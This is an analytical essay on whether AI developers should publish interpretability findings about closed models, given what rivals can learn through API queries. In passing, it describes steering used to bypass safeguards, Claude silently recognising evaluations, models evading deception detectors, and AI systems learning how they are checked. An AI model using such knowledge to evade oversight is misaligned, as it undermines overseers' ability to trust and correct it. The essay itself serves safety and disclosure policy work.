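The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces similar readings for a model's inner layers. It measures how small changes to a hidden vector affect the model's later processing, averages this over many positions in text, and uses the result to read out the concepts present at each layer. Anthropic introduced it in a July 2026 paper on Claude. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays Anthropic's announcements, the paper found that Claude maintains a small set of representations it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The lens itself would reveal the model's width and depth, but a sentence describing this finding does not.

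### Downloadable tools and the open-weight control

OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 also provides a useful control, a full set of downloadable autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Each feature direction has 768 entries, which matches the model's width, but this revealed nothing new about the architecture because both the width and the model were already public. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, likewise reveals no architectural secrets.

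These releases can still teach people something. Gao and colleagues describe GPT-2 small features that respond when a token breaks a repeated pattern, and others that respond to text inside nested quotation marks and promote the closing tokens. Researchers with only the weights could find such features, but they would first have to train an autoencoder.

The GPT-2 small release could give a rival research insight into training autoencoders without revealing anything about GPT-4. Releasing the GPT-4 dictionary as well would have revealed facts about GPT-4 itself, starting with its width, but it would not have given a rival a working copy. An autoencoder only approximates the activations at one point in the model, and OpenAI thought that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

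Anthropic has also released tools for open-weight models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of the J-lens, with code, downloadable lenses and an interactive demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. A lens contains one matrix for each layer it covers, and each matrix takes a hidden vector as input. Publishing a complete lens for a closed model would therefore reveal the model's depth and width.

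Shone and Dunlap also studied open-weight models, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and their findings revealed nothing about Claude's architecture. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that steering these models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appeared to hide it instead.

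### Interactive access

A service that returned a closed model's activations for customers' own prompts would leak the most. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's demonstration is interactive, but its users could already download the model.

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature. This was a very limited form of interactive steering of a closed model. Anthropic chose the feature and its strength, and users received only text, so they had no practical way to recover the feature's direction. Letting customers steer any feature would also create a risk unrelated to copying, because Templeton and colleagues found that steering could get around the model's safeguards.

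Some newer tools return words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that translates Claude's activations into readable text. If Anthropic let customers run the tool on their own prompts, customers might recover some of the reasoning that Claude's API now only summarises. Worked reasoning is valuable for distillation, so a tool like this could leak capability even though its text would not reveal the model's width or anything else about its architecture.

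### What queries cannot reveal

The main findings of these studies are about which features a model has, how it reaches an answer, and which analysis methods work on a large model. No published query attack reveals any of these.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found that when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before answering Austin, although it also seemed to use a more direct association between Dallas and Austin. The answer alone can't reveal the intermediate step, because a model that had memorised the answer to the whole question would also say "Austin".

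A customer can still look for indirect evidence. For example, if a model often names the wrong state's capital, it may be working out the state first and sometimes getting it wrong. Psychologists similarly infer mental processes from people's mistakes and reaction times. Evidence from queries can make one explanation more likely than another, but it is less direct than an experiment on the activations.

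Some internal states don't show in a model's output. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, natural language autoencoders showed Claude treating 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, as an evaluation, compared with less than 1% of real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on them. Claude's responses didn't reveal this difference. The finding affects how much people should trust test results, but it is hard to see how it would help a rival build a model.

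Findings like this may become more common. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Customers with access to Mythos could partly check this by asking for immediate answers to difficult questions, but the answers wouldn't reveal the unwritten steps.

The table applies the measuring procedure to the main examples. "Beyond queries" means that no known query attack reveals the fact.

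| Model and year | Form of disclosure | Fact disclosed | Could queries reveal it at the time? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | Method and selected features | Sparse autoencoders work on a large model | No | Beyond queries |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | Selected features | One direction responds to many kinds of coding error | No known way | Beyond queries |
| GPT-4, 2024 | Method and feature website | The number of layers may be a multiple of six | No known way | Beyond queries, but a weak hint |
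| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 | Method and worked examples | The model represents Texas before answering Austin | Only indirect evidence | Beyond queries |
| Claude, 2026 | Method and summary figures | Claude treats 26% of a benchmark's problems as tests | No known way | Beyond queries |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | Statement | The model solves more problems without written reasoning | Partly | Easier to learn |
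| GPT-2 small, 2024 (open) | Downloadable dictionaries | Width of 768 | Already public | Redundant |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 (open) | Tokens a neuron promotes | One neuron promotes "John" in unrelated contexts | Anyone can study the weights | Adds understanding, but no secret |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 2026 (open) | Interactive lens | Width and depth | Already public | Redundant |

### What rivals can learn from open models

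Instead of reading these studies or querying the closed model, a rival can learn from other models. A company that trains its own language models can examine their activations directly, and anyone can study open models, some of which have more than a trillion parameters. For general findings about how language models work, research on these models is a better comparison than the query baseline.

The recent debate about neurons shows how researchers can use open models, whose weights anyone can download, to reconsider conclusions drawn from closed ones. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet's neurons were significantly harder to interpret than its features, judging the neurons largely by the inputs that activated them. Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron contributes to the output of an open model, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once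 in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their result is a reason to reconsider the finding about Claude 3 Sonnet, but it doesn't overturn it, since both the model and the method were different.

Outside companies have also produced detailed findings. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an atlas of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Their colleague Cammarata makes the broader claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

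Exact figures transfer less easily from open models to closed ones. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold. A rival could not reliably predict the share or the number for Claude or GPT from a single open model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

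Open models are therefore a good substitute for published methods and general findings, but a poor one for facts about a particular closed model. Most of the facts companies have published about their closed models, such as how often Claude recognises a test, would do little to improve a competitor's product. A likely exception is the findings of an investigation that traces unwanted behaviour to its cause. Lindsey describes a growing need for such investigations and for clear public accounts of what they find. If the cause was a choice of training data or reward, a full account would reveal part of how Anthropic trains its models, which a rival could not learn from queries or an open model.

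## Does the baseline justify disclosure? The argument and its objections

A comparison with the query baseline shows how much a publication would help rivals, but it doesn't settle whether to publish. A simple argument for publishing goes like this:

1. Rivals can already learn a certain fact about the model by querying it.
2. Publishing the fact would therefore add little to what they know.
3. Publishing it would help people make AI safer.
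4. So the developer should publish it.

A small formula shows where the argument can go wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a given rival learns the fact even if the developer says nothing, *H* the harm if the rival learns it, and *B* the benefit of publishing. Once the fact is public, the rival is almost certain to know it, so publishing is worthwhile if

B > (1 − p) · H.

The probability *p* that a rival would learn the fact without publication depends on whether the rival would run the attack. The existence of an attack therefore doesn't justify the argument's assumption that *p* is close to 1. Suppose a $200 attack reveals the fact, but only one rival in ten would ever run it. Then *p* is 0.1 for a typical rival, and publishing does 90% of the harm it would do if there were no attack.

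### What rivals could do and what they actually do

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) examines a similar argument in AI companies' safety policies. Some companies say they may weaken a model's safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones, because anyone who wants to misuse a model could use the competitor's. Williams and colleagues point out that this argument works only if these people know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both together. For a disclosure, the equivalent conditions are that rivals know about the query attack, can run it easily and gain nothing from combining its results with the publication.

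Rivals may not know about an attack for years after it becomes possible. Carlini and colleagues took about three years to see a use for their attack, and there is no public record of anyone using it on OpenAI's models before late 2023. If OpenAI had discovered the attack privately and published its models' widths on the grounds that customers could already measure them, most rivals would have learned something new.

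Running an attack also takes more effort than reading a paper, which is free and lawful. Queries cost money, and a rival that uses the answers to build a competing model breaches OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. The provider may also notice and respond, as Anthropic reportedly did when Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills. A developer usually doesn't find out who has read a paper or what they did with it.

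Well-funded rivals can bear these costs. Roughly estimating a model's width might cost $440,000 in late 2026, far less than training a leading model. Public accusations may not deter them either, since Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek and later reported much larger campaigns by both. If those reports are right, *p* is close to 1 for the capabilities these companies are already copying.

It doesn't follow that *p* is high for the model's width, because a rival doesn't need to know the width for distillation. There is no public evidence that any of the accused companies has tried to measure the width.

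### A comparison that expires

If OpenAI had published the width of a GPT-3.5 model in January 2024 because it was cheap to measure, the API changes that March would have made that reason obsolete, but the number would have stayed public. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, warn that publication is hard or impossible to reverse. Readers may have saved copies, and someone who remembers a method can rebuild it.

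New attacks can also move the baseline the other way, such as a recent one that estimates a closed model's size from its text alone. A developer can't undo publication, but one who waits can still publish later, when the fact may be cheaper to obtain through queries.

Leaked facts also become less sensitive with age. OpenAI has shut down all five models whose widths the 2024 attack revealed, so publishing the two widths that remain secret would probably do little harm now, unless newer models share them. However, delaying publication hurts safety research, because findings about a model's behaviour are most useful while people are still using the model.

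One way to balance these considerations is to review disclosures about more advanced models more strictly, as Tse and colleagues recommend for open-weight releases. In their framework, a model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them needs only lighter measures. By the same reasoning, a study of a company's best model deserves closer review than a study of one that open models have overtaken.

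### Closing the leak instead

When OpenAI learned that customers could measure the widths of its GPT-3.5 models, it asked the researchers to withhold the figures and then changed its API. The first premise was true at the time, but OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion. Using the premise to justify publication would also, perversely, let a developer with a careless API justify publishing more than a developer with a careful one.

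Suppose a fact can leak through three independent channels, each with a 90% chance of revealing it to a given rival. With all three open, the rival has a 99.9% chance of learning the fact. Closing one channel reduces this only to 99%, so no single channel seems worth closing, and opening a fourth seems harmless. But closing all three would keep the fact secret, and a developer who considered one channel at a time would never reach that conclusion.

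Whether a developer should close a channel depends on the drawbacks of closing it. A provider can remove logit bias, though this inconveniences some customers, but it can't stop customers from seeing the model's answers, because the answers are the product. The argument for publishing is therefore much stronger for facts about a model's behaviour than for facts about its architecture.

### Small increases that add up

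The debate over companies' safety policies has raised further objections to this kind of reasoning. Williams and colleagues count thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, and at least six of these frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sets conditions for relaxing its requirements in response to another developer. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

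Google DeepMind's policy is the most relevant to leakage because it concerns the security of a model's weights. Its September 2025 framework permits weaker security for a model if its capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of less secure, publicly available models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also appears to permit this comparison for security when the other models are open, according to Williams and colleagues, but is less clear about other safeguards.

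One of their main objections is that companies can rarely verify a competitor's capabilities or safeguards. A developer considering a disclosure has an easier task because it can attack its own API and compare what the attack recovers with the actual model.

They also warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for the others. This could happen with disclosures too, if developers treated a competitor's publications as permission to publish the same facts about their own models. But that would misuse the query baseline, because rivals learn nothing about the width of Claude from the published width of a GPT model.

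Tse and colleagues raise a more serious worry, that small increases in risk could compound. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore argues that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on the risk they will tolerate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A company can compare a new model with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or with the riskiest models already available. The second comparison can make every new model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

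Companies could apply both ideas to disclosures. The fixed baseline would be what outsiders could learn from queries alone as of a stated date. The limit might be that a company's publications, taken together, must never let outsiders calculate a current model's hidden vectors. Anthropic's safety policy is a partial precedent. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's regular Risk Reports now assess both overall and marginal risk.

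Some critics would abandon the concept of marginal risk altogether. The post *Marginal Risk is BS* criticizes institutions for using it to justify unacceptable risk-taking. One reply is that developers don't justify their work this way, but instead believe that their own contribution improves the chances of a good future. The criticism is fair where a marginal figure replaces any judgement about total risk, but less persuasive where the figure is one measurement among several.

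Marginal reasoning is also unreliable when two disclosures reveal the same thing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could argue that exposure at that mine made no difference, but some courts would hold all the owners liable. Similarly, if one paper states a model's width and another prints a complete feature direction, either paper is enough to reveal the width. If two teams at the same company each assume that the other's paper will appear, both papers could pass review.

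Disclosures can also reveal more together than separately, as a feature dictionary and a short table of token effects might. One team could review all of a company's disclosures together and record what each has revealed. This would catch simple duplicates but miss any combinations the reviewers didn't think of. They would also have to consider papers by outsiders, who may study the same API without telling the company.

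### Why leaked capability says little about research insight

The alleged distillation campaigns are the best evidence that rivals extract something valuable from closed models. But the rivals extract capability rather than knowledge of how the models work internally, so the campaigns can't show that a paper about Claude's internals would be redundant.

Hobbhahn and Chan are mainly concerned with research insight. They ask whether published findings might advance AI capabilities faster than alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They describe three ways this could happen:

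- An attempt to make a network easier to interpret could also make it more capable.
- A finding could inspire someone to design a better model.
- Interpretability tools could speed up ordinary development, for example by showing whether fine-tuning has taught a model a particular concept.

In 2023 they knew of no example of the first. For the second, they cite two capability papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada".

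One paper that prompted the debate introduced H3, a language model design that replaces most of the attention layers with another mechanism. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one commenter says that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. The commenter argues that almost all attempts to build additional structure into neural networks eventually lose to simple methods with more computing power, a pattern known as the "bitter lesson". But the commenter lists important exceptions, including residual connections and layer normalisation, which are both standard in today's models.

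*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits interpretability with more influence, arguing that long study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements, including work on attention sinks (tokens that attract a lot of attention for no obvious reason). Much of this study was informal and didn't use the structured methods that now dominate the field, so it is weaker evidence about the kind of paper that Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

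A record of mostly harmless publications isn't very reassuring. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to have most of the impact, so five minor papers that caused no harm are weak evidence about a major one. They also suggest that interpretability may have contributed little to capabilities only because it wasn't yet very good. If so, the record up to 2023 is a poor guide to late 2026, when Anthropic's interpretability team looks for the causes of unwanted behaviour in the company's current models.

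Hobbhahn and Chan also collected other researchers' opinions. Neel Nanda considers indirect effects on capabilities too hard to predict to be worth worrying about, and would ask only whether a result directly helps someone improve capabilities without helping anyone understand models. Stephen Casper notes that techniques for making models more interpretable often make them perform worse, and that research too risky to publish may not be worth doing.

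In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one person argues that publishing helps interpretability progress relative to capabilities, because few people work on interpretability and many work on capabilities. Another doubts that anyone can separate the two, since understanding a network well enough to control it also helps people improve it. The commenter compares this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into one branch for reactors and another for bombs.

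The argument about relative progress seems strong for ordinary findings, which mostly interest other interpretability researchers. It is weaker for a rare discovery that would make models much cheaper to train, because many more people are ready to exploit it. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly see very little risk in describing another circuit of a known kind, and more in foundational findings that could change how people design or train models. They would share the riskiest work with a small trusted group first and publish low-risk work widely.

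Queries reveal hardly any of this insight, so the first premise of the argument for publishing it is usually false. A developer who wants to publish needs another justification. One is that other researchers would soon find the same thing in open models, though if they would need six months, for example, publishing gives rivals the insight six months early. The other is that the benefits outweigh the help to rivals.

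### Who benefits from publication

The first and third premises are in tension. If rivals can learn a fact through queries, safety researchers can too, which suggests that publishing it helps neither group much.

A large AI company could easily pay for an estimate of a model's width, but most university groups could not. Academics are also less likely to open fraudulent accounts or ignore a provider's terms. Publishing a fact that is available but expensive therefore helps honest researchers with little money more than it helps the rivals that developers worry about most.

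To justify disclosure, a fact also has to be useful, which the query baseline doesn't measure. A model's exact width does little for safety, unlike the finding that Claude often recognises when it is being tested.

Hobbhahn and Chan give several reasons why publishing interpretability research usually helps. Other researchers can find mistakes in it and build on it, and newcomers can learn from work that would otherwise circulate only among insiders. Researchers also take more care over work they expect to publish. A comment on their post quotes the writer 1a3orn, who compares interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which improved because thousands of people used them and made small changes. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

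Publication can also harm safety. If researchers publish a tool for detecting deception, a developer might train its model until the tool finds no deception, yet the model might still deceive people in ways the tool can't detect. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some tests in reserve for this reason. They add that future AI systems may read published descriptions of how people check them. So the third premise probably holds for most interpretability papers, but a developer can't assume it holds for all of them.

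### When the reader is a rival state

The query baseline may understate what a rival state can learn about a model, because a state may also be able to hack the developer or recruit its employees. The developer usually can't measure how much a state could learn this way, and the risk of espionage is a stronger reason to improve security than to publish.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance the most capable AI systems worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information about other strategic technologies, or give the rival a chance to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table applies these risks to interpretability disclosures.

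| Risk | What the query baseline shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI worldwide | Almost nothing | Whether the finding helps anyone build stronger models |
| Advancing the rival | Which capabilities and architectural facts the rival can already obtain | How much a new method would speed up the rival's own research |
| Exposing sensitive information | Whether the model reveals the same information in its answers | Whether the information is safe to share at all |
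| Enabling harmful acts | Which attacks already work through the API | Attacks that need knowledge of the internals, and sabotage of shared tools |

The baseline is most useful for the second risk, but only for facts about an existing model. Rivals can already copy much of Claude's coding ability, so a paper describing that ability would help them little. But a paper on a better way to find the cause of a model's errors could help them with every model they build. The company publishing the paper already has the method, so publishing it narrows the company's lead even if everyone's models improve.

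Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the third risk with research on how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure, which might require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. An interpretability study of a model's knowledge of cyberattacks could raise a similar problem, because its examples might include details that the model would refuse to give a customer. The relevant baseline is therefore what people can get from the model despite its safeguards.

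The fourth risk depends mostly on how the work is disclosed. A joint project or shared research tool might let a rival insert a backdoor, but a published paper does not. A paper can still help someone attack the original model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, explains that attacks designed with access to a model's internals are generally stronger and more efficient. But researchers used open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed. A state can do the same, so it may already have considerable ability to attack a closed model.

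Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research and judge that cooperation is easier on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They don't assess interpretability research, so their conclusions don't show that sharing it with a rival state is safe.

Their reasoning suggests that most interpretability research is closer to evaluation than to verification. Verification is less risky because it mainly checks claims that both sides already know, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation can uncover new information, as most interpretability research aims to do, and may involve sharing techniques that bring out a model's best performance. An interpretability method that only confirmed an agreed claim about a model's internals would be closer to verification.

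Sharing with a rival can also benefit the leader. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. A method for detecting a dangerous fault in AI models might meet the same conditions if its developer could explain it without describing a particular closed model. Then the harm *H* in the formula could be negative, because the rival's improved safety would benefit everyone.

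### Access without publication

A developer can also let outsiders study a model without publishing what they see. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss important problems. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. The auditor can find prompts where it doesn't, but it might still do so on other prompts. It would be stronger evidence that the model reliably treats both groups alike if a classifier couldn't detect a user's politics anywhere in the model's internal representations.

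*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on the advantages of query access, which works on any kind of model, shows how the system behaves in practice, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. The two positions are compatible, and a developer could reserve deeper access for questions that queries can't answer.

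Research APIs and secure rooms on the developer's premises would allow such tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues also describe a variation in which auditors get complete access to a mock model, develop tests on it, and submit them for the developer to run on the real one. On-site work has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to inspect nuclear facilities.

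Legal duties could reduce the remaining risk. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements, and American law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues also suggest a process for resolving disputes when a developer considers an auditor's request too revealing. They warn that developers have strong incentives to limit outsiders' access unless the law requires them to grant it. Some developers make voluntary arrangements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on external review of its Risk Reports and on what the company may redact from the published versions.

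Supervised access changes the argument for publishing, because auditors can examine work that hasn't been published. If a few auditors can establish that a model has a dangerous fault, the public may need only their conclusion and enough detail to judge it. But auditors can't replace a research field, because closed reviews don't help newcomers learn or let thousands of people test and improve a tool.

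Supervised access in a secure room can stop auditors from taking the weights, but it can't stop them from remembering an unusual training method. This risk is greatest when auditors examine the developer's code, data and records, as Casper and colleagues recommend for tracing problems to their source. Confidentiality agreements help, but they are harder to enforce for an idea than for a file. The developer's own employees may be a larger risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.
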